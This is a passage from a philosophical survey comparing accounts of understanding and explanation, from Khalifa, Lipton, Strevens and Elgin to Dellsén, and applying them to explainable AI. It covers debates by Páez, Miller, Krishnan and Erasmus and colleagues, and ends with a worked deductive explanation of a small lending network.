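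An example from Duncan Pritchard makes Khalifa's minimum for understanding look too low. Faulty wiring burns down a house, and a father tells his young son that this was the cause. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why it burned down. On Khalifa's definition the boy has minimal understanding, since he believes a true explanation. Khalifa can reply that hardly any context has standards so low that we would say the boy understands. That fits ordinary speech, but it means we learn very little about people from the fact that they meet the minimum.

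Khalifa also argues that the minimum requires more than it seems to. To believe that q explains p, a person must have the concept of explanation, and he thinks having that concept already involves being able to answer what-if questions. De Regt and Höhl object that a student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit and not know what would happen if a resistor replaced one of the LEDs. Khalifa seems to have a problem either way. If belief doesn't require being able to answer such questions, someone who has learned an explanation by rote meets the minimum. If it does, the student and the boy don't believe the explanations they have heard, which is hard to accept.

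Ylikoski also finds Khalifa's theory too thin on explanation. Khalifa lets readers supply their own account of explanation, so he can say little about trade-offs between the virtues of explanations or about how explanations relate to one another, though both matter to his notion of a nexus. This is awkward for XAI, where a short explanation usually loses some accuracy and someone has to judge which version gives more understanding.

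### Lipton's cases

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued, in a paper published posthumously in 2009, that people can understand why something is so without an explanation. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring: knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, of what could have happened, and of how different phenomena fit together. If people can get these benefits in another way, they can understand without an explanation.

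In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa grants for the sake of argument that Lipton's cases are genuine examples of understanding without an explanation, but replies that explanation remains the ideal. He claims that for every such case, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give all the same understanding and more.

Mars sometimes seems to stop, move backwards against the stars for some weeks, and then go forward again. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see that this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars without being able to put it into words. For Lipton, an explanation has to be explicit, so this person understands without one. Khalifa argues that if explaining requires words, a person who can also describe what the orrery shows knows something extra, namely which words refer to which causes. If explaining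 doesn't require words, the orrery user already has an explanation. Khalifa supports the second possibility with the example of a mute man who explains a machine in sign language. If the man is explaining, it is hard to say why someone who points and demonstrates is not.

The second possibility is much more convincing. Knowing what the word "overtake" refers to is knowledge of English and adds little to a person's grasp of Mars. Strevens reaches a similar answer more directly: he denies that a person must be able to state a proposition to grasp it. On this view, Lipton's case shows that understanding doesn't require a *spoken* explanation, and the remaining disagreement is whether the word "explanation" covers what a person has grasped but cannot say.

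**The expert user.** Lipton's scientist comes to understand a complicated machine by becoming expert at using it, but cannot say what she has learned. Khalifa answers this as he answers the orrery, but the case is weaker. Most people who can ride a bicycle don't know the physics that makes it possible. A user who knows that flipping a switch starts an oscillator knows one cause of its starting, and to that extent understands why it starts. She may still not know why the switch has that effect. Skill shows that a person understands the connections she can control and correctly predict, but it may not show that she understands why those connections hold.

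Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one to test the idea that heavier bodies fall faster. If they did, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster. Lipton holds that someone who follows this argument understands why acceleration cannot depend on mass, although the argument mentions no cause. Strevens replies that it relies on a hunch that tying on a rope makes no real difference to falling. If that hunch is part of the correct explanation, the listener has implicitly grasped part of an explanation; otherwise, the listener only has an impression of understanding. Khalifa sees the argument as a refutation of a rival explanation, one that anyone who knew the right explanation could also reject.

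Khalifa's description fits better, because Galileo's argument proves less than it seems to. It does not rule out that lead falls faster than wood because of its material, since the two tied together would then fall at some speed in between, without contradiction. A person who has only this argument knows that acceleration does not depend on mass, but still needs to learn what it does depend on.

In a rigged boxing match, Baker is the better boxer but has agreed to lose to Able in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks him out with a lucky punch. Lipton thinks that a spectator who knows only about the deal understands why Able won. Strevens disagrees, because this spectator has the wrong explanation of the result. Khalifa grants her a little understanding, since she correctly believes that Able would have won without the punch, but points out that someone who knows about both the deal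 and the punch understands more. That seems right, but a spectator who also says that Able won *because* of the deal has a false belief, and being right that he would have won without the punch doesn't make up for it.

Thomas Kuhn held that scientists learn from exemplars, worked problems that teach them to see new problems as similar. Lipton thinks this gives them knowledge of how phenomena fit together, by analogy rather than explanation. A familiar analogy is Darwin's comparison of natural selection with pigeon breeding. Breeders change a breed over generations by choosing which birds to mate, and Darwin argued that the struggle to survive has a similar effect in the wild.

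Khalifa asks whether a person who draws such an analogy grasps the general pattern behind it. In Darwin's case, the pattern is that offspring vary, they inherit their parents' traits, and some leave more descendants than others. Someone who grasps this pattern, even tacitly, already has the outline of an explanation, while someone who sees only a resemblance between farms and forests cannot say what takes the breeder's place in the forest and understands much less. Lipton's claim is weakest here, because an analogy that helps more also contains more of an explanation.

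By 2017 Khalifa no longer granted that these people properly understand. He said they had "proto-understanding", which Ylikoski summarises as some grasp of the explanatory role of a piece of information, short of proper understanding. This is partly a change of label, since the people in the examples know exactly what they knew before.

Khalifa's 2013 concession is more interesting for XAI because it assumes there is a better explanation that people can come to know. By "reasonably good" he means, among other things, that the explanation makes no superhuman demands. Correct explanations of falling stones and boxing matches easily meet this condition, but the full calculation inside a network with millions of weights does not. If nobody finds a shorter correct account of such a network, its users may have no better explanation to aim for, and an inferior kind of understanding may be the best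 they can get.

### Understanding a whole subject

Lipton considered only understanding why something is the case. Other philosophers argue that this leaves out most of what people mean by "understanding". Jonathan Kvanvig argued in a 2003 book that understanding a subject requires grasping "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information", so some of the connections a person grasps may explain nothing. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2001 that people can understand things that are not propositions, such as a work of art or the layout of a subway network. Catherine Elgin likewise treats understanding a whole discipline or body of information as basic, and thinks that single propositions contribute to it through their place in the whole.

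A subway example illustrates the view that understanding need not require an explanation. One passenger has memorised that she must take the red line to a certain station and change to the green one. Another understands the network, so she can find a different route when that station closes. Most of what the second passenger has grasped, such as where the lines cross, does not look like an answer to a why-question.

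Khalifa replies that objectual understanding is only a large amount of explanatory understanding. The passenger who understands the network can explain why a closure at one station crowds the platforms at another, why the detour takes longer, and why two lines rarely run late together. Khalifa insists on comparing equally demanding cases, so it is unfair to compare thorough mastery of a network with a bare ability to say why one train was late. When both kinds of understanding are equally thorough, he finds no philosophically important difference between them. The reply is persuasive for subways and climates, where each connection a person grasps explains some possible event.

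The claim that understanding requires explanation is less persuasive for systems in which some events have no explanation. Kvanvig gives the example of an electron that goes one way when, as far as physics can tell, nothing made it do so. A physicist can understand the electron's behaviour very well without being able to explain why it went that way on that occasion. Khalifa could answer that the physicist can explain the probabilities, and that her understanding extends exactly as far as those explanations. But then she understands the system partly through knowing what cannot be explained, and it is not obvious that this knowledge is an explanation of anything.

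Stephen Grimm argued in 2011 for a reduction in the opposite direction, treating understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. On his view, to understand something is to grasp how the parts of a structure depend on one another, so that a person can see how a change in one part would change another. Someone who understands why a light came on grasps a structure with two parts, the switch and the lamp, and sees that the lamp depends on the switch and not, for instance, on the radio.

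Grimm and Khalifa agree that the two kinds of understanding differ only in size, but it matters which one a philosopher starts from. Khalifa starts from belief in a correct explanation, so he must credit Pritchard's boy with a little understanding. On Grimm's view the boy has none, because he has not yet grasped any dependence between wiring and fire, beyond a sentence saying that there is one. Grimm also gives a better reason for caring about what-if questions, because on his view the ability to answer them directly expresses what the person has grasped.

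Finnur Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* (2020) treats dependence, not explanation, as fundamental to understanding. On this account, a person understands a phenomenon if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it does and does not depend on other things, and of what depends on it. Better models give better understanding. An explanation normally cites only what the phenomenon depends on, but a doctor who knows the causes of high blood pressure but not its effects hardly understands it. Understanding a coincidence also includes knowing that it is one, even though it may have no explanation.

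This is a strong argument against the view that understanding a phenomenon means having an explanation of that phenomenon. It is weaker against Khalifa's position on understanding whole subjects. The effect of high blood pressure on the heart explains heart failure, so it adds to the explanations that make up someone's understanding of the subject. Khalifa's idea that an explainer also knows which rival explanations are false accounts for many coincidences. Dellsén's argument still applies to phenomena that depend on nothing. A person can have an accurate model of such a phenomenon and no explanation of it, and on Khalifa's view nobody understands why it occurs.

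### Whether understanding must be true

Pritchard's house fire also shows why most philosophers think understanding-why is factive. If an arsonist started the fire, the father who blames the wiring does not understand why his house burned down, even if he has an excellent grasp of how faulty wiring starts fires. Strevens gives the example of people who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Even if their story had the form of a scientific explanation and they followed every step, he says, they would not understand how the canyon came about.

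Elgin denies that a whole body of understanding must be true. Copernicus thought the Earth travelled around the Sun in a circle. Kepler corrected this to an ellipse, and later theories have corrected Kepler. Elgin argues that each step improved our understanding of the planets, so the earlier astronomers must already have had some. Likewise, a child who learns that humans descended from apes has started to understand evolution, although biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor.

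Elgin's other argument concerns idealization. Scientists study gases using the simplified molecules of the kinetic theory, and evolution using models of infinitely large populations. Elgin calls these "felicitous falsehoods". They bring out features that the model shares with real things and that a more accurate description would obscure with detail. On her view, the falsehoods themselves contribute to understanding, so scientists are not waiting to replace them with truths.

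Strevens distinguishes the literal content of an idealized model from its explanatory content, the claims that must be true for the model to explain anything. A physicist who explains why Boyle's law roughly holds with the ideal gas model, which sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, is claiming that these forces make no difference to whether the law roughly holds. Similarly, a biologist who assumes an infinite population to explain the spread of a trait is claiming that population size made no difference to that spread. Such claims can be true or false. An economic model with perfectly rational agents is correct only if people's irrationality makes no difference to what the model explains, and Strevens remarks that this is often far from obvious.

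This answer gives a test for separating harmless falsehoods from harmful ones, which Elgin's phrase alone does not. But a student can use the ideal gas model skilfully without having a view about which forces make a difference. Strevens then has to say either that she grasps this without realising it or that she understands less than she seems to, whereas Elgin does not have to choose between these.

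Moderate factivists, among whom Páez counts Kvanvig, Moti Mizrahi, and Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, take a position between these two. They require only the central propositions to be true. On this view, Copernicus can count as understanding the solar system because he was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, even though he was wrong about a detail of its path. But it is hard to say in advance which propositions are central. Copernicus cared a great deal about circular motion, and it is easy to call a belief peripheral once astronomers have shown it to be false.

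Under what Khalifa calls quasi-factivism, understanding requires it to be approximately true that q explains p. On his account, scientists such as Joseph Priestley, who studied combustion with the phlogiston theory, were at best on the right track. De Regt and Höhl object that scientists have discarded so many successful theories that they may discard the present ones too, in which case we may have no scientific understanding at all. Khalifa can reply that approximate truth often survives a change of theory, as it did when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. This reply does not help with the phlogiston theory, because phlogiston turned out not to exist.

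For XAI, it matters whether a falsehood occurs in an account of a whole system or in an answer to one why-question. Even Páez, who wants to relax the demand for truth, notes that philosophers often defend relaxing it for objectual understanding, but that relaxing it for understanding-why remains controversial. An auditor who wants a rough picture of how a lender's network treats people may therefore tolerate errors that a rejected applicant asking about one decision should not. A separate dispute arose over whether simplified models of neural networks are more like the ideal gas or more like phlogiston.

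### What each account would require for an AI model

All of these philosophers except Páez were writing about science and everyday life. The requirements below extend their accounts to a person who claims to understand an AI model or one of its outputs.

| Account | Is an explanation necessary? | May it be false in places? | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strevens | Yes | Only in what a model literally states; its claims about what makes a difference must be true | A grasp of a correct explanation of the output, including how the output follows from it |
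| Khalifa | Yes | Slightly, since approximate truth is enough | At least a belief in a roughly true explanation of the output; better understanding requires more explanations and a comparison with rivals |
| Lipton | No | The route may be false, but the knowledge gained may not | Knowledge of what caused the output or what could have changed it, even if the person cannot put it into words |
| Pritchard | Yes, for a single output | No, for a single output | The true cause of the output and some idea of how it had that effect |
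| Kvanvig | Only as one kind of connection among others | Yes, at the edges | A grasp of how many facts about the model fit together, with the central ones right |
| Grimm | Not as a separate requirement | Hardly, since he treats understanding as a kind of knowledge | The ability to see how a change in an input or an internal part would change the output |
| Dellsén | No | Yes, if the account is accurate enough | A sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what the system's behaviour depends on, and of what depends on it |
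| Elgin | No | Yes, even centrally, if the falsehood is felicitous | A simplified picture that brings out real features of the model and lets the person reason well about it |

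## The first case for making understanding the goal (2016–2020)

The philosophers compared above disagree about understanding, but each has a definite question in mind, which XAI researchers in 2016 lacked. Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers called a model "interpretable" without saying what the word meant. Lipton, a computer scientist and not the Peter Lipton of the orrery example, began by asking why anyone wants an interpretable model.

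Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test examples leaves out something they care about. A firm that screens job applicants, for example, wants its choices to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but ethics is hard to turn into a number that a program can maximise. Lipton found five such concerns in the literature: trust, the discovery of causes, good performance under changed conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

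One of his examples shows why changed conditions matter. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

Lipton then distinguished two responses from researchers, transparency and post hoc interpretation. He divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, as anyone can with the lender's network. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether engineers can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Post hoc interpretation may give useful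 information about a model without showing how it works.

This sorting undermined the common belief that linear formulas are interpretable and neural networks are not. A formula with thousands of terms is harder to simulate than a small network. Even the sign of a single weight can mislead. A model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. Lipton was also wary of post hoc methods, because an engineer who adjusts them until users are satisfied may produce explanations that are plausible but false. He noted that people already give such explanations, as when admissions officers attribute a decision to "leadership" when it reflects racial bias.

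### Everyday explanations and scientific models

Lipton asked authors to say which sense of interpretability they meant, and Tim Miller wanted them to find out what people expect from an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that XAI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions, even though those who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

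Miller drew four conclusions from the survey. People ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and certain biases affect which causes they select. A cause satisfies them more than a statistical pattern does. Explaining is also social, since the explainer adapts the account to what the listener already believes. Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the number of legs is a good answer, because spiders have eight and beetles six. The number of wings would also be a good answer, but the user doesn't need both.

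Miller had already defined interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and he treated explanation as one way to gain that understanding.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, used Miller's findings to criticise surrogate models, which the field favoured. They thought surrogates resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails, whereas someone who receives a surrogate usually doesn't know where the surrogate fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues accepted that a surrogate lets an expert answer what-if questions within its domain, but they doubted its value for people affected by a model's decisions.

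They preferred to tell that person how the input would have had to differ. A program can find the answer by searching for altered data *c* that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(*c*) − T)² + d(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the original data, f(*c*) is the model's output for the altered data, T is the output the person wanted, and d is a measure of distance. The program raises λ until the output has to match T. If T is 0.5, the edge of approval, the closest point by straight-line distance to the rejected applicant's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.8 and 0.3. Any point slightly inside that edge is approved.

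This method does not approximate the network, so Mittelstadt and colleagues could say that such alternatives "can be computed exactly". But the alternatives may not be relevant to the applicant. If her tax record is correct, she cannot raise that figure, and a different measure of distance would have produced a different alternative.

### Páez's three reasons

Páez drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with scientific models. Scientists routinely gain understanding from simplified models, so if surrogates are like them, XAI researchers should welcome the similarity. To support this, he argued more generally in his 2019 paper that researchers should make understanding their goal, and that they cannot choose good methods until they know what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision.

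Someone like Khalifa would say that XAI needs only to find adequate explanations and that understanding will follow. Páez does not dispute this view of science, but he gives three reasons for denying that it applies to opaque models.

Páez's main argument is that opaque models can't be explained to the standard of truth that science requires. Scientific explanations are factive, meaning they must be true, and every objectivist theory of explanation assumes that researchers have access either to a thing's inner workings or to all the causes and probabilities that bear on it. Páez thinks opaque models block this access. He calls many of them "stochastic" because engineers introduce randomness when they select data, train the model and evaluate it, and he holds that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its layers. One can truthfully explain a network's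 general design and purpose, but that doesn't account for a specific decision. He argues that understanding need not meet the same standard of truth.

He also appeals to the variety of people who use these systems. A physics student is supposed to eventually master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. What they can understand depends on their background and interests, so XAI researchers have to study both.

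The remaining reason concerns trust, which many researchers hoped explanations would produce. Páez points out that a user may have an accurate model and a clear account of its output and still not trust that output. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, which depends on the user's goals, resources and willingness to take risks.

The points about users and trust support Páez's conclusion less than the point about truth, which is the only one that separates understanding from explanation as a goal. A person can adapt an explanation to a listener without changing what makes it an explanation. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report Juan Durán's complaint that XAI researchers confuse the structure of explanations with the pragmatics of giving them, and think that it applies to Miller's paper. It seems to apply here too. A cautious doctor may understand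 a model very well and still refuse to act on it, so understanding does not guarantee trust any more than explanation does.

### Other routes to understanding

If explanations are out of reach, something else has to provide the understanding. Páez takes several routes from Peter Lipton, whose cases of the orrery and the skilled machine user appeared earlier, and adds maps and idealized models. He then matches them with methods that XAI already had:

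- Tinkering corresponds to LIME, and to image methods that cover up parts of a picture to see which parts matter.
- Reasoning from examples corresponds to programs that report the most similar cases in the training data, much as a doctor cites earlier patients.
- Idealized scientific models correspond to surrogates, such as a short decision tree.

Some systems also produce accounts in ordinary words. These come closest to everyday explanations, but Páez notes that they can be as false as the reasons people make up when pressed.

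Páez favours surrogate models, provided that they fit the original closely enough, their makers are open about where they fail, and the intended users can follow them. Testing the last condition requires experiments, and there were few in 2019. In one that he cites, 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or lists of rules. Páez thought the group was too small and uniform to support much of a conclusion. He also observed that a large survey of XAI methods contained no real experiment on how long people need to understand a surrogate, although that time matters to a doctor who has ten minutes per patient.

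### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Páez accepts only some kinds of understanding as a goal. He borrows Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld's distinction between mechanistic and functional understanding. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit between the battery and the buzzer has closed, and also because its owner wanted to wake at seven. Someone who grasps the circuit has mechanistic understanding, and someone who grasps the purpose has functional understanding. People often prefer functional accounts, which seem to take less mental effort and make it easier to generalise from one case to similar ones.

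Páez classes methods like LIME, which relate inputs to outputs without examining the model's inner workings, as functional. He writes that aiming only for functional understanding means trusting the model like an oracle. It gives no assurance that the model will cope when conditions change, he argues, because past success may rest on patterns that no longer hold. Methods of this kind also tend to follow users' preferences, which invites oversimplification. When a decision causes harm, a court needs to know why the model went wrong, which its earlier accuracy can't explain. Finally, a user who changes inputs and watches the results learns only rough generalisations, whereas real what-if reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. Páez therefore holds that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model, except where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

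The worry about changed conditions is serious, but the pneumonia model shows that a functional method can sometimes address it. A doctor can find the problem without looking inside the model by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. But she has to think of testing asthma, whereas a list of the model's rules would have shown her the problem even if she hadn't.

Páez's classification is also not stable enough for his argument. The psychologists' functional understanding is about purposes, and LIME does not reveal the purpose of anything. A bigger problem is that engineers can build a surrogate from inputs and outputs alone. One example is the rule that imitates the lender's network, "reject only if one input is above 0.75 and the other below 0.25". Anyone could find it by testing pairs of numbers, and it does not show what the two middle units do. Páez counts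 linear approximations among his surrogates, and the formula that LIME fits is a linear approximation. So if LIME does not give a grasp of the mechanism, many surrogates don't either.

### Whether the obstacle is truth

The claim that true explanations are impossible rests partly on the idea that networks are stochastic. Randomness in training helps to explain why a network ended up with particular weights, but not why the finished network gave a particular output. Once the weights are fixed, an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the lender's network will give inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 a score of 0.3 every time. Many language models do choose each word partly by chance, but from probabilities that the network has calculated from the input. Even real chance would not rule out explanation, since Páez's own list of traditional explanations includes those that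 cite probabilities.

Engineers also have access to the inner workings. They can rerun the calculation with any change they like, which is far more than a climate scientist can do with the climate. A complete printout of one calculation is true, but nobody can take it in. Mittelstadt and colleagues identify this problem when they describe the functions as too complex for people to comprehend, and Zachary Lipton's test of whether a person can simulate a model in reasonable time also concerns human capacity. Páez mentions the millions of interdependent values in a network too, but he treats them as a barrier to truth.

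A shorter account can also be true if it claims less. "The network would have approved you if your tax record had shown 0.5" is true, simple and exact. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) makes a similar point against Durán and Karin Jongsma, who had argued that a tool for explaining a model only moves the problem, because users then need a reason to believe the tool. Buijsman answers that methods which measure the importance of features, or find the smallest change that alters an output, correctly report part of the model's behaviour. He agrees that they do not make the model transparent. A heat map may show that the area around a shovel mattered, when the network responded to the shovel's colour or shape and has nothing like our concept of a shovel.

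An explanation that is true in this sense still depends on the question it answers. To measure how much a pixel matters, a program has to replace it with something. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if the replacement is grey, grey pixels seem to have no effect, and if it is a blurred copy of the picture, the network seems to ignore colour. Each result is correct for the comparison made, but a user who doesn't know what that comparison was will misread the result.

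So Páez's argument needs restating as the dilemma that Beisbart and Räz describe, between accounts that are too complicated and accounts that are false. That would still be a reason to accept simplified models, but it would not separate understanding from explanation, because an explanation would exist even if people could not fully grasp it. Khalifa could largely accept this. The restated argument also leaves open whether researchers will find a shorter true account, although Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research suggests that explainability may never catch up with the growing complexity of models.

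Páez could answer that the printout is not an explanation, since nobody can learn why anything happened from a list of meaningless numbers. This is a better argument than the one from chance, but it depends on what an explanation must contain, and so on theories of explanation, which Páez went on to attack directly.

### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned in 2020 whether XAI needs this sort of goal. In *Against Interpretability*, according to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), she found the key terms too unclear to guide anyone. Defining an interpretable model as an understandable one does not help without saying what "understandable" means and whether people should understand the output, the inner workings or the justification. She also separates causes from justifications, since a person who describes the firing of her neurons has given no reason for her opinion.

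Her more damaging point is that people want interpretability only as a means to reliable, fair and usable systems, and there may be other ways to get them. Buijsman goes through the cases. On a reliabilist theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so a strong track record can justify believing a model's outputs. Engineers can look for discrimination by checking outcomes and training data. Krishnan even thinks that users can handle disagreement between a model and a human expert without following the model's steps, as long as they know which indicators each relied on. If a loan officer rejects our applicant after telephoning her employer, and the network rejects her because of the gap between two figures, their agreement should make the lender more confident because the two sources are independent.

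The objection applies to Páez as much as to his opponents, because he also treats understanding a model as a means, in his case to justified trust and legal accountability.

Buijsman's reply mainly concerns individual outputs. A model with a good record may fail on unusual inputs. Software can flag these inputs but can't show whether the model handled a particular one sensibly, while an account of the model's reasons might. He admits that whether people catch more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question. He is also unconvinced by the argument about disagreement. When two doctors reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms, we ask for their reasons, because a list of the symptoms each one considered doesn't settle who is right. Nor should a model's agreement with an official reassure anyone if they agree because they share a bias.

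Buijsman grants Krishnan's point about discrimination, at least in principle, and says he has given no positive argument for requiring explanations. His reply shows that the substitutes she proposes are imperfect, but not that understanding is worth having for its own sake.

Others accept that opacity matters only because of its effects. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, counts opacity as a problem in medicine insofar as it may prevent models from working on new patients or doctors from using them well. Knoks and Raleigh think a record of accuracy is sometimes enough, as with a network that reads standardised scans of one organ, where the next input will look much like the earlier ones.

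Krishnan's argument that other methods can replace explanation is weaker for two purposes. The first, which she mentions herself, is scientific discovery. Scientists who use a model to make discoveries want causal explanations, which no substitute would provide. The second, which Pedeferri raises in response to her, is meeting people's right to know how a system assessed them. If a rejected applicant has such a right, a statistical proof that the lender is fair does not satisfy it. Krishnan's argument works best for engineers and regulators, who mostly want the system to behave well, and worst for the applicant.

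### The stated aims in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Cynthia Rudin, who wants engineers to build models that people can follow from the start, called the term "explanation" misleading in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The title of *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) still has the word in quotation marks.

Miller's view that explanations are contrastive, selective and social has remained influential. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), a study of systems that combine images and text, adopts it. The study treats XAI methods partly as tools for diagnosing a model and partly as a meeting point between human vision and the machine's inferences. The broad definition in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) makes understanding the goal, as Páez wanted, but uses "explanation"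 in the loose sense he rejected.

The philosopher Rémy Demichelis comes closer to Páez's own position. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024, published in English in 2026), he argues that researchers should speak of interpretability and give up explainability, by which he means an account as free of ambiguity as mathematics. He compares a complete account of a network to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is useless because it is as large as the empire it depicts. But he also holds that a person's own sense of having understood is the only possible evidence that they have. Trout's work on hindsight and overconfidence is a strong reason to want better evidence, and Páez himself later turned to how successfully people use a system.

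## Whether existing theories of explanation are enough (2020–2024)

Páez's case for changing the goal of XAI depended on the claim that nobody can explain an opaque model by the standards of science. A year later, Erasmus and colleagues replied that philosophers of science had already worked out several such standards, and that neural networks meet them. In their view, computer scientists who devise new meanings for "explanation" are needlessly repeating that work.

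Erasmus and colleagues, who were thinking mainly of medicine, deny that accurate, complex systems are less explainable. Many people assume that they are, and many also think that doctors need an explanation before they can judge whether a system deserves trust. Together these ideas imply that the more accurate a system is, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it, which is odd because accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. Rejecting the first idea avoids this result.

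### Four theories and one medical program

Their example is a program that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The program is a standard 18-layer neural network, ResNet-18. The first 17 layers scan the image with small filters, and the last turns the results into a score for each of four categories, from fatty to dense. The researchers used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, with 41,479 of the images for training and 8,977 for testing. On the test images, the program matched expert assessments 77 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent when the choice was only between dense and not dense. In use at the hospital, the figures were 90 and 94 per cent.

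All four theories describe a process that connects an explanans to an explanandum, but they disagree about what that process is. In Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological theory, it is a deduction from true premises that include at least one law. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. Its movement follows from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. To explain one classification of a mammogram, they would list every weight in the network, the connections between its units, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the program chooses the most probable category, and then derive the category by arithmetic.

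Hempel designed the inductive-statistical theory for events that involve chance. Such an explanation cites a statistical law and makes the event probable without guaranteeing it. For example, a BRCA1 mutation raises the probability of breast cancer, so a patient's mutation can explain why she has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues apply this theory to the program's accuracy instead of to single images. They would explain its high rate of agreement with experts by citing the training procedure and the collection of mammograms.

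Salmon's causal-mechanical theory explains an event by locating it in a network of causal processes and interactions. A process is causal if it can carry a mark, meaning a change made at one point that persists further along. An interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other's structure, as when noise-cancelling headphones play a sound wave that is the mirror image of the noise outside. In the breast-density program, Erasmus and colleagues count inputting the image and each layer's operations as processes, and the signals between units as interactions.

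Finally, the new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain a phenomenon by identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, with no gaps from start to finish. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, with ribosomes and RNA molecules as entities and binding as one of the activities. In the network, the entities are units and layers, and the activity is signalling. Mechanists stop at whatever level a field treats as basic. Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to go below the units to the electronic circuits until someone finds a classification that depends on a feature of the hardware. They add that an artificial network is in some ways easier to explain than a brain, because its units have no chemistry.

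They call all of these "explanation-sketches", Hempel's term for outlines whose details still need to be filled in. A computer that stores the network could fill in most of them automatically.

### The indefeasibility thesis

They use these theories to argue for the indefeasibility thesis, the claim that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They argue for it one theory at a time.

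The deductive case is the clearest. If a scientist replaces one law in a deduction with several more detailed laws that together entail it, whatever followed from the old premises still follows from the new ones. She could add the friction of the table, the starting distance of the magnet and the equations for magnetic force to the explanation of the steel bearing, and it would be more tedious to read but still a deduction from laws. The two causal theories work similarly. When a biologist discovers more molecules in a mechanism, it turns out to be more complicated, and some of its activities may even be random, but it is still a mechanism.

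Erasmus and colleagues know that this lets in some poor explanations. In a familiar example, someone casts a spell on salt, and the explanation of why it dissolves in water mentions the spell, although salt dissolves anyway. They accept that mentioning the spell makes the explanation much worse, but they still count it as an explanation. They do not think explanations of neural networks have this problem, because a network's weights, unlike the spell, contribute to the result.

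The thesis is less secure for the inductive-statistical theory, as one of Hempel's own examples shows. Most people with a streptococcal infection recover soon after they take penicillin, and this explains why a certain patient recovered. If we add that her strain was resistant to penicillin, her recovery becomes improbable given the evidence, and Hempel required the explanans to make the explanandum highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the explanation is now less successful but still an explanation. However, they also say that the BRCA1 mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if the probability of cancer given the mutation were lower, so some additions do remove an explanation on this theory. The penicillin explanation is undermined by the content of the added fact, not the number of facts, and the thesis can survive if "adding complexity" means only adding detail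 that leaves the probability high.

The thesis is also more modest than the claim that essentially everything is explainable, which is how Páez later read it. Each of the four arguments starts from an explanation somebody already has and shows that adding detail does not spoil it. This doesn't guarantee that scientists have an explanation of every complicated event, since the relevant facts may be lost. Networks are an unusually favourable case because the computer stores every weight.

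### The deduction on a small network

The lender's network is small enough for anyone to write out a deductive explanation in full. Suppose that an applicant has a stated income of 0.8 and a taxed income of 0.2. The general premises are:

- For every application, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2).
- For every application, h2 = max(0, x2 − x1).
- For every application, y = 1 − h1 − h2.
- The network approves an application if y > 0.5 and otherwise rejects it.

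The particular circumstances are that x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2. So h1 is 0.6, and h2 is 0 because 0.2 − 0.8 is negative. The score is 1 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.4, which is not above 0.5, so the network rejects the application.

A shorter deduction reaches the same conclusion from one general premise, that the network rejects any application whose two figures differ by 0.5 or more. The four premises of the long deduction entail this rule, so the long deduction only replaces one law with several others. This is the kind of complication Erasmus and colleagues had in mind. Both deductions are valid, and all their premises are true.

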